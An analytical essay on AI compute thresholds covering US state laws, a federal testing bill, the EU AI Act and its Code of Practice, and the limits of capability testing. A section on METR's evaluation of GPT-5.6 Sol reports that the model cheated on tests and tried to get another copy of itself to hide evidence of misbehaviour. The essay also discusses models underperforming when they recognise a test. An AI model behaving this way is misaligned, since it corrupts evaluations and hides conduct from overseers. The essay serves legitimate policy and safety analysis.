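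At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 operations and $5 million about 7 × 10^24. The distillation test could therefore have reached models trained with less than a tenth of the compute set by the main threshold. As compute became cheaper, both dollar limits would also have corresponded to more operations, without anyone amending the law. If prices halved, $5 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^25 operations.

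Under the 2025 version, a developer's findings could also make it illegal to release a model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, that version prohibited releasing a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The final text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no cost test, distillation test or ban of this kind. It repeats California's definitions almost word for word, including the $500 million revenue tier. As in California, a large developer sets its own capability thresholds and tests its own models. No test result exempts a model or company from the law. Penalties are now up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

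New York's law gives officials more information than California's about which companies are covered. From 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect, a large frontier developer may not develop, release or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement must name the company, its main owners and its contacts for officials, and the developer must renew it at least every two years. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, and those companies will share the cost of running the scheme.

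A company that fails to register can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid charges and other penalties. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company in the top tier. The public list may be a stronger incentive to register, since a well-known developer's absence would be obvious.

The statute does not require a company to report its training compute when it registers, but the office can decide what other information the statement must contain. It can also make rules requiring further reports if they would help safety and transparency. New York could therefore ask for compute estimates or more detailed test results without a new law. It could not use these powers to exempt a harmless model, because the statute itself defines a frontier model.

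Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The law exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities. The final version leaves out the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState.

### Illinois and the independent audit

Illinois restored the audit requirement. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with such a law. The bill had passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

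The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same compute threshold and revenue tier as the other two laws. Large frontier developers must register and pay a fee from 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, they must also have a published framework and hire an independent auditor every year. A company that becomes a large frontier developer later has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

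The auditor must have access to technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year.

The law entitles the auditor to see all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer published with redactions. To protect its secrets, the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material failures and assesses the developer's internal controls.

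The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Both offices can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it, so the auditor will often see more than the officials who enforce the law.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from relying solely on developers' own documents to independent verification. This is a real change, but the auditor checks whether the developer complied, not what the model can do. If a developer promises in its framework that biologists will test each model for two weeks, the auditor can check whether they did. The law does not require the auditor to repeat the tests or decide whether two weeks was enough. It also does not let the auditor clear a model,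 so a company whose model proves harmless must hire an auditor again the following year.

Violations of the Illinois law carry the same maximum penalties as in New York, and only the Attorney General can enforce it, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

### The three states and the EU

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the state laws as following one core template. They differ from the EU AI Act mainly in how a model enters or leaves the regulated class.

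| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trigger | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Extra criteria | The Commission can designate a model whatever its compute | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties |
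| Who tests the model | The provider, though the Commission can run its own evaluations | The developer | The developer | The developer, with an outside audit of compliance from 2028 |
| Can results lift the duties? | Yes, if the Commission accepts the provider's arguments | No | No | No |
| Who revises the number | The Commission | The Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology | The Legislature, advised by the new office | The General Assembly, advised by the emergency management agency |

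An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change California's definitions by regulation, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that lawmakers removed this power. In all three states, then, only the legislature can change the compute threshold or its effect on a particular model.

### The case for a bright line

The main advantage of a fixed threshold without rebuttal is certainty, which California's legislators evidently valued. Under SB 53, the officials who review the law's definitions must aim for ones that are simple, that companies can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Allowing rebuttal would make the definitions less simple and harder to apply before training, because a company's status would also depend on how an official judges its evidence.

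The states also avoid having to decide challenges, which would require the emergency and financial agencies that run these laws to gain much new expertise in judging benchmarks and forecasts.

A right to rebut is worth little if the duties are light. If a challenge costs a company $500,000 in extra testing and legal fees and succeeds half the time, it is worth bringing only when success would save more than $1 million. A smaller frontier developer in California has to publish a short report for each new model, which should cost far less than $1 million. A large developer with several frontier models would save little by exempting one, since it would still need a framework for the others.

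A bright-line compute threshold also gives developers one less reason to test weakly, because a low score can't exempt a model from the law. Large developers may still benefit from weak testing, since keeping a model below their own capability thresholds may let them avoid expensive safeguards and bad publicity.

### The case against

The argument that the duties are light is weaker in Illinois. Suppose the carmaker uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train one general-purpose model that answers questions in its cars, and the model is well behind the frontier. Its car sales put the company in the top tier, so it needs a framework for catastrophic risks and an annual independent audit. The audit could easily cost more than a serious one-off examination of the model, but even a thorough examination would not end the duty.

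Such cases should become more common as compute gets cheaper and companies behind the leaders cross the threshold. The revenue tier exempts small companies from the heavier duties, but not large companies with harmless models.

A bright-line threshold also excludes dangerous models trained with less compute. The European Commission can designate such a model individually, but none of the three state laws gives an agency that power. In its findings, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that new legislation may then be needed.

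SB 53's whistleblower rules narrow this gap slightly. They refer to the dangers of foundation models generally, so they can protect an employee who warns about a model below 10^26 operations. But they protect only employees of frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or started to train another model above that threshold.

For publishing basic information and reporting accidents, the states' approach seems better than the EU's, because a mistaken classification imposes little burden and a procedure for correcting it could impose more. The annual audit is harder to justify when companies have no way to be exempted. Illinois could keep its fixed threshold for registration and reporting but let a company skip the audit if independent testers found that none of its models was close to having a dangerous capability. The company would have to repeat the tests after any major change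 to a model.

### A federal bill with government testing

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill with the same threshold and much heavier consequences for crossing it. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing programme within 90 days of enactment. Every developer of a system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part.

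The bill covers any AI system above that threshold, not just general-purpose ones. A weather model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations that could do nothing else would fall outside SB 53 but would have to go through the federal programme.

If the department asked, a developer would have to hand over material such as its code, training data and model weights. The department would offer standardised, classified tests of how likely the system was to escape control, deceive its operators, threaten critical infrastructure or help a foreign adversary build weapons. Its red teams would need expertise comparable to that of sophisticated attackers. Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks found.

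A company that did not take part could not release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The state laws, by contrast, cap the penalty for each violation.

The bill would add the independent testing that the state laws lack, but it sets no pass mark. A developer complies by taking part and giving the department what it requests. A developer could therefore release a system that performed alarmingly in the tests, unless another law prevented it, and one whose system proved harmless would still have to stay in the programme. Compute only determines which systems are tested, and the results go to the developer and to Congress without deciding the system's legal status.

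The senators seem to have intended this as a first stage. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to use the results to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including possible licensing requirements. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The department could propose a new definition to replace the 10^26 threshold, but Congress would have to approve the change by joint resolution before it took effect.

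The bill does not appear to have left committee. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists the bill's latest action as referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on "their AI bill", which may have been this one.

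*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate draft under negotiation that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, which could put all three state thresholds in doubt. Those bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Hawley was also promoting a plan to make companies liable for harm caused by AI agents they had recklessly designed, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. If Congress does not pass the testing bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the senators will have to reintroduce it.

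## What capability tests can prove, and when they can be run

Laws that allow rebuttal and laws that don't both rely on capability tests. A provider in the EU needs test results, or at least a forecast of them, to take a model out of the regulated class. A large developer in California, New York or Illinois needs test results to follow its own safety framework. But it is much harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability than to show that it has one, and the EU puts that harder burden of proof on the provider.

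### Why a success proves more than a failure

A single genuine success shows that a model can find a serious software flaw and write working code to exploit it. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools.

Chance can also hide an ability. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of its attempts. If testers let it try ten times, there is about an 82% chance that every attempt will fail. With 100 attempts, that chance is still about 13%. An attacker who runs the model 1,000 times can expect about 20 successes.

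A success can mislead too, for example if the model exploited a fault in the test or saw the answer during training. Testers can often discover this by reading the record of what the model did, but no record can show whether a model that failed would have succeeded with a better tester.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) discusses Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology exam questions correctly and still be unable to help a non-expert make a weapon.

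Righetti's argument applies to tests that are much easier than the real task. If a model fails a basic virology exam after experts have done their best to help it, it is unlikely to guide anyone through the laboratory work. A provider that wants to rebut a presumption should therefore choose easy tests and make a serious effort to get the model to pass them. This can work only for fairly weak models, because strong ones will pass. To show that a strong model is dangerous, testers need something closer to the real task, and Righetti suggests a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a biological weapon.

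### Whether a model leads, and whether it is dangerous

Most challenges under the AI Act will be about whether a model matches the most advanced models, which is a different question from whether it is dangerous. A leading model might have few dangerous abilities because its training data contained little about weapons, while a model well behind the leaders of 2028 might be able to do everything that worried testers about the leaders of 2026.

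Under the European Commission's moving standard, the provider of that 2028 model could have a good case for leaving the class even if the model were as dangerous as its 2026 equivalent. It would be less dangerous only if hospitals, software companies and others had improved their defences in the meantime.

Comparing two models is easier than measuring how dangerous one of them is, because some errors cancel out. If weak testing lowers every model's score by 10 points, the ranking stays the same. But this works only if the same testers put the same effort into each model. Suppose a provider tests its own model carelessly, gets 75%, and compares this with the 85% that a competitor achieved with its best prompts and tools. If careless testing lowered the provider's score by 10 points, the two models are equally capable.

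A regulator can use the comparison to decide where to look for danger. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, says that in its first year it concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art. That was a reasonable use of limited staff, but it is not a good reason to assume that the models it passed over were safe.

### What a credible negative result needs

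The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets detailed standards for testing. It calls the effort to draw out a model's full abilities "elicitation". Testers must use state-of-the-art methods that minimise the risk of missing an ability, including one that the model deliberately hides. They must be at least as good at elicitation as the people likely to misuse the model, and must give the model the kind of tools it is likely to have in use.

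Testers may rewrite their instructions, let the model compute for longer, connect it to other software or fine-tune it. Fine-tuning is particularly informative because if a model still fails after further training on similar tasks, poor instructions and deliberate underperformance are less likely explanations.

Testers also need the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A model that refuses every question about viruses scores zero on a virology test, but someone who steals it may be able to train the refusals away. Under the Code, testers should therefore have access, where appropriate, to a "helpful-only" version if one exists. Testers may also need access to the model's internal calculations and its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering.

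Under the Code, testers must have enough time, computing power and engineering help to find software bugs and model refusals that lower the scores. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods. The team must have relevant expertise, shown for example by holding a PhD, having designed a widely used test or having worked in the field for three years.

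The results must be internally valid, informative about the world outside the test, and reproducible by others. The provider must also give the AI Office at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These samples help check a negative result, because an expert reading them might notice that the model nearly succeeded or misunderstood the task.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the methods of eight developers with the Code's standard. It records practices including flexible limits on how much text a model may produce in cyber tests, and "pass@5" scoring in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under pass@5, a model passes a task if any of five attempts succeeds. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would pass about 67%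 of tasks, so a provider can make a model look much weaker by reporting only single attempts.

A provider contesting the presumption wants its model to score low, so it has little reason to draw out the model's full capabilities. Scholefield and colleagues note that many researchers recommend third-party testing because of such conflicts of interest. An outside team has less reason to test weakly, but developers know their own models best, and some claim to get better performance from them than outsiders can. The outside team therefore needs enough access to get the performance the developer could.

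Lastly, a provider deciding whether a risk is acceptable must, under the Code, leave a margin for weak elicitation and for abilities the model may gain after the tests. Heim and Koessler cite post-training improvements equivalent to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, which suggests how large the margin may need to be. Compute for the largest training runs was growing fourfold a year when they wrote, so such improvements were equal to about 14 to 26 months of that growth.

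METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, has shown how testers can build in such a margin. It concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking, and further incremental development of similar models, were unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or through a model copying itself and escaping control. When it later tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it checked whether that conclusion covered the new model.

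METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete half the time. METR estimated this at 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. It considered this in line with the existing trend and found no important change in the model's design, training incentives or access to tools, so it judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement.

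A provider could do the same in a rebuttal by stating which later changes its evidence covers and which would require new tests. The Code already requires part of this, since a provider must describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for considering a model acceptable would no longer hold.

### The tests in the EU Code of Practice

The Code requires every signatory with a model in the systemic-risk class to assess four risks:

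- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The provider must also look for other systemic risks. For each of the four listed risks, it defines measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It then tests the model, estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market, and then assess it again.

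As under the US state laws, EU providers set their own tiers, but they must explain them to the AI Office. By the time of release, a provider must normally submit a report with all the relevant test results and its reasons for going ahead. It can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith.

The provider must also arrange tests by qualified, independent outsiders. It can skip this step if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty. After release, it must give an adequate number of independent testers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

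These requirements are lighter for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have completed the full assessment or have been on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025. The provider must also know enough about the reference model and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

To qualify, the new model must not raise a materially different risk scenario or have any known difference in its design, abilities or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. It must also score no higher than the reference model on every relevant benchmark, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. A lower average score is therefore not enough. A model that scored 65% on general tasks, against the reference model's 70%, could still fail to qualify if it scored 55% on virology and the reference model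 scored 40%.

If a model qualifies, its provider doesn't need outside testers before or after release, and doesn't have to publish a summary of its report. If the model qualifies for every risk, the provider can also skip the report's regular six-month updates. The provider still has to assess the model, which stays in the regulated class. If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

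A provider can justify lighter testing by comparing its model with one whose risks it considers acceptable. In some ways, this is a better use of weak evidence than a full rebuttal. The AI Office continues to receive reports about the provider's model, and the comparison bears more directly on danger than a comparison with the most advanced models does.

But one weakness is that an older model can serve as the reference without ever having gone through the full assessment. The concession also gives little help to a company whose models are improving. The European company in the earlier example can't use its own previous model as the reference if the new one is better, and it is unlikely to have enough information about a competitor's closed model. Companies releasing smaller or weaker versions of models they have already assessed probably benefit most.

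### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

Even experienced testers with good access may not get a clear result. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, to a version without the usual guardrails, and to the raw chain of thought.

METR used its standard set of software tasks, but the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the instructions prohibited. In one case, it concealed code in a preliminary submission to reveal how a hidden test would check its work. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested using the same software.

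The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. When METR discarded the attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval ran from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. A shortage of long tasks adds to the problem. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

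These results would make it hard to say whether GPT-5.6 Sol matched the most advanced models. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.6 Sol appears to be behind that model if METR counts cheating as failure, and ahead if METR discards it or counts it as success. A provider hoping to rebut the presumption would prefer that cheating count as failure.

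How to score cheating on a test depends on what the test is meant to measure. Cheating should count as failure if a customer wants to know how much honest programming a model can do, but some of it is evidence of capability if a regulator wants to know whether the model can break into computer systems. The Commission should therefore require providers to choose a scoring rule before testing and to report the results under other reasonable rules as well.

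METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not pose the most serious risks it examined, and in particular that it would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research. Such a conclusion can be reliable despite a poor measurement if the model is far from the danger level. It would be much less reliable for a model close to that level, or for a provider trying to prove that its model is slightly behind the leaders.

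The evaluation also shows the limits of outside testing under a private agreement. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to review and approve its post. METR understood the review as a check for confidential information and says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR says the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A regulator that relies on outside testers needs the right to receive their findings directly.

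### Models that recognise a test

A negative result is also less reliable if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Suppose a model can complete 80% of a set of tasks, but recognises a quarter of the set as tests and deliberately fails those. If it recognises easy and hard tasks equally often, it will score 60%.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, measured how often models recognised that they were being tested. They found evidence that models secretly broke rules less often when they recognised a test. This finding about behaviour does not prove that models commonly hide their abilities, but it does mean that a good result may partly reflect the model's awareness of the test.

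METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. The incidents that OpenAI reported to METR included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported this behaviour, because this suggested that the company would also notice worse behaviour. METR gave some credit to OpenAI's decision not to train the model on its chain of thought, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. METR would be more worried by a future model with far fewer visible problems, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

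METR's reasoning is plausible, but the incidents OpenAI found can't show how many it missed. METR says testers can't settle this in an ordinary evaluation before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems. A provider that relies on a low score should at least let the testers read the chain of thought and fine-tune the model on similar tasks.

### What happens when tests can free models

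The example of 200 invented models shows how much these errors matter. The original threshold caught 18 of the 20 dangerous models and 40 harmless ones. Suppose testers examine all 58, correctly clear 38 of the 40 harmless models (95%), and every model they judge harmless leaves the regulated class. The table compares fairly good tests, which miss 20% of the 18 dangerous models, with poor tests, which miss half. Fractional model counts in the table are averages.

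| | Tests miss 20% | Tests miss 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that stay in the class | 14.4 | 9 |
| Dangerous models that the testers clear | 3.6 | 9 |
| Harmless models that the testers clear | 38 | 38 |
| Share of cleared models that are dangerous | 9% | 19% |
| Share of remaining models that are dangerous | 88% | 82% |
| Share of all 20 dangerous models in the class | 72% | 45% |

Before testing, 31% of the models in the class are dangerous. After testing, more than 80% of the models still in the class are dangerous, whichever tests the regulator uses. But the share of cleared models that are dangerous roughly doubles when the tests are poor. A regulator can therefore act on a positive result without knowing exactly how thorough the testers were, but it needs to know this to act safely on a negative one.

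Even with the better tests, a cleared model is about six times as likely to be dangerous as a model below the compute threshold. The two would be equally likely to be dangerous if the tests missed only about 3% of the dangerous models above the threshold.

Letting test results remove models from the class also lowers the share of dangerous models it includes from 90% to 72%, or to 45% with poor tests, because testing models already in the class can only remove models, not add any. The benefit is that 38 companies with harmless models no longer have unnecessary duties.

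Suppose, as before, that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The better tests remove 38 false alarms but add 3.6 misses, which are as bad as 72 false alarms, so the regulator would do better not to exempt any models based on these tests. On these figures, rebuttal is worthwhile only if the tests miss fewer than about 11% of the dangerous models. The earlier argument that quick rebuttal justifies a lower threshold did not count dangerous models cleared by mistake, so it depends on good tests.

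A second team could help considerably. Suppose a model can leave the class only if two teams clear it, each team misses 20% of dangerous models, and their mistakes are unrelated. Together they would miss only 4% of dangerous models and still clear 36 of the 40 harmless ones, so about 2% of the cleared models would be dangerous. But if both teams used the same prompts and tools, they would tend to miss the same models, and the second team would help much less. Outside testers should therefore design some of their own tests rather than only repeat the provider's.

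### Before, during and after training

The quality of a test also depends on when it takes place. Early testing leaves more time to act on the results, but reveals less about the model that people will eventually use.

| Stage | What testers can examine | What a success shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Smaller models built in a similar way | The larger model will probably have the ability | Little about the larger model |
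| During training | A checkpoint, or saved copy of the unfinished model | The finished model will probably have the ability | Little by itself, though it can improve a forecast |
| Before release | The finished model with its tools | The model has the ability | A good deal, if testers meet standards like the Code's |
| After release | The model in use, with newer tools and methods | An earlier negative result no longer holds | The earlier result still seems sound |

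Under the Code, providers must run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points they choose in advance. They can set these points by date, training compute, stage of development, or changes in the model's tools and users. These tests don't have to meet the standards for elicitation and outside testing, so they can be automated benchmarks. If the results are worrying, the provider must look more closely or begin a full assessment.

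The European company in the earlier example needs 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its model. It could save and test a checkpoint at 10^25 operations, after about 18 days, and another at 2 × 10^25, after about 37 days. If either checkpoint could already help a non-expert with a dangerous experiment, the company would have a month or more to strengthen its security before pre-training ended.

If the checkpoints failed, the company could still use them to improve its forecast. The September forecast had to extend to a model with 38 times as much compute, but a forecast from the first checkpoint would have to extend to only 3.8 times as much, and one from the second to 1.9 times. If the European Commission kept the case open, it would wait only a few weeks for these results. The company should briefly fine-tune each checkpoint before testing it, because an unfinished model may fail only because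 it doesn't follow instructions.

Results that meet the Code's full standard would take much longer. Pre-training ends on 9 December. If post-training takes six weeks and the tests take 20 business days, the results will come in mid-February, about five months after the notification deadline. A provider has to plan for this early, because the Code requires it to complete its safety framework, including the points at which it will run lighter tests, within four weeks of notifying the Commission.

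Testing continues after release because a model's abilities can change. Under the Code, a provider may have to write a new report if the model gets further post-training, new tools or a large increase in the computing power available for each answer. If the provider deliberately makes such a change, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model to customers. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months.

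### Duties that can apply before the results

A regulator has to impose some duties before it has good test results, because somebody must pay for the tests and protect the model in the meantime. According to Heim and Koessler, the two main purposes of compute thresholds are to let regulators see possible risks and to make companies invest in understanding them. Notification and testing serve these purposes directly, and both can begin before anyone knows how capable the model is.

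Security is the best case for taking removable precautions before test results arrive. A company can relax its security if the model turns out to be weak, but it can't undo a theft. The Code lets providers strengthen security in stages as a model becomes more capable. It also exempts a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

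Safeguards against misuse can usually be put in place a little later. A filter that blocks questions about weapons isn't needed until people can use the model, so a provider can design it during training and decide how strict to make it after seeing the test results. But the provider has to count its own employees and automated systems as users, because some companies use their models internally long before release.

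A ban on releasing a model before testing is also reasonable, because it ends when the tests do. A permanent ban, or an order to stop training, is a much more serious mistake if the model is harmless. Compute alone is too crude a measure to justify either, but a dangerous test result at a checkpoint could justify pausing training.

Scholefield and colleagues propose an international treaty that would work partly in this way. Developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models to evaluations and red-teaming. AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to study and test advanced AI, would set the threshold and approve the intervals for testing during development. The institutes or other public bodies would carry out some of the tests, with access to at least part of a model's internal workings. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the country concerned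 would have to ensure that development paused.

Scholefield and colleagues call the treaty conditional because the pause would depend on what the auditors found. The treaty would go further than the AI Act's procedure for contesting a classification, which determines only whether the extra duties apply. It would also make testing more independent than the Code does, because a public body would judge the results and the developer would not set its own tiers.

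The proposal is less clear about inconclusive results. Scholefield and colleagues say that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the pause follows only if the institutes determine that it does. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol had been subject to the treaty and the institutes had only METR's three estimates. They might not have been convinced that the risk was acceptable, but they would have had trouble proving that it wasn't. Development would then stop if the developer had the burden of proof and continue if the institutes had it.

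They recognise that current tests can't certify a model as safe, and note that the UK institute has said the same. Their treaty would therefore also require audits of the developer's security and management. The institutes could ask for a "safety case", a structured argument that uses several kinds of evidence to show that the risk is below a set level. The decision would then depend less on any one score. But for a new model, much of the evidence would still come from capability tests, so a weak negative result would leave a large gap in the argument.

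If a test of an early checkpoint is inconclusive, it seems best to let training continue, provided the developer tightens security and tests again soon. Before release, the developer should have to resolve the uncertainty, because it may be impossible to recall a model that people have downloaded. The length of the pause should depend on how quickly better tests can be run, so the treaty would need a deadline for the institutes as well as the developer.

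A negative result could also reduce a company's duties rather than end them. In the 200-model example, the better tests wrongly clear 3.6 dangerous models. If the companies had to keep running light tests, and these later caught half of the 3.6, the class would include 81% of all dangerous models instead of 72%. The AI Act does not require such tests once a provider has won its challenge.

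## Dangerous models below the threshold and revising the number

Retesting cleared models doesn't catch a dangerous model that never crossed the threshold, so the law needs a second way to bring a model into the class. It also needs a way to revise the threshold, because companies keep using more compute and getting more capability from each operation.

### Strong models below 10^25

The best-known example comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In December 2024 it released V3, a general language model, and a month later R1, which reasons at length before it answers. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. According to DeepSeek's technical report, it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is about a third of the EU threshold.

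The hardware figures are consistent with this. DeepSeek reports about 2.66 million chip-hours of pre-training on H800s, an export version of Nvidia's H100. The chips would have needed to average about 35% of the H100 peak speed used in the earlier examples, which is plausible.

R1 started from V3, and DeepSeek later reported that the additional training took about 147,000 chip-hours, or roughly 5% more. The total is therefore probably below 4 × 10^24. DeepSeek also reported that R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. This suggests that in at least one important area R1 was close to the most advanced models, which are the AI Act's standard for high-impact capabilities, although a mathematics score doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

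A more recent case is Kimi K2.5, the open model from January 2026 on which Cursor built Composer 2.5. Its developer, Moonshot, says it trained the previous version on 15.5 trillion tokens, then continued training it on about 15 trillion more to make K2.5. The model uses 32 billion parameters for each token, which gives about 5.9 × 10^24 operations. Post-training would have had to add about 70% to bring the model over the EU threshold, and Moonshot has not published enough to rule this out. If the 5.9 × 10^24 operations are the 15% of Composer 2.5's compute that Cursor did not supply, Composer 2.5 took about 3.9 × 10^25 in total.

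### How fast the required compute falls

Better methods let a company reach the same capability with less compute each year. The table shows how many operations would match what 10^25 operations achieve today, at three rates of improvement.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.6 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
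| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

The middle row is close to the usual estimate for language models. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is five to 14 months, which corresponds to yearly improvements of about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. A sixfold yearly improvement is therefore a little above the top of the range.

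DeepSeek's V3 offers a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. If V3 had only matched GPT-4, the compute needed for that level of performance would have fallen by a factor of about 2.8 a year. V3 was better, so the true figure for this pair is higher, but one pair of models from different companies is weak evidence for a trend.

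Estimates differ partly because researchers measure different things. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown at OpenAI found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had fallen by a factor of only about 1.7 a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the current factor was about four a year, and he could draw on methods that outsiders can't see. Measures based on loss also leave out most of what post-training adds, such as the compute savings behind GPT-5.

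A single yearly rate may also misdescribe the gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) attribute most of the measured improvement to changes that save more compute in larger training runs, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They conclude that small models have improved much more slowly than the usual figures suggest. If they are right, the lower right corner of the table is too pessimistic, and a regulator should worry more about models slightly below 10^25 than about models a hundred times smaller.

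### Compute spent when people use a model

A training compute threshold also doesn't count the compute a finished model uses for each answer. A model like R1 performs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations for each token it writes, two for every active parameter. If a user has it write 50,000 tokens of reasoning 100 times and picks the best answer, the total is about 3.7 × 10^17 operations. That could noticeably improve the answer, yet the user could do it almost nine million times before matching the compute used to pre-train V3.

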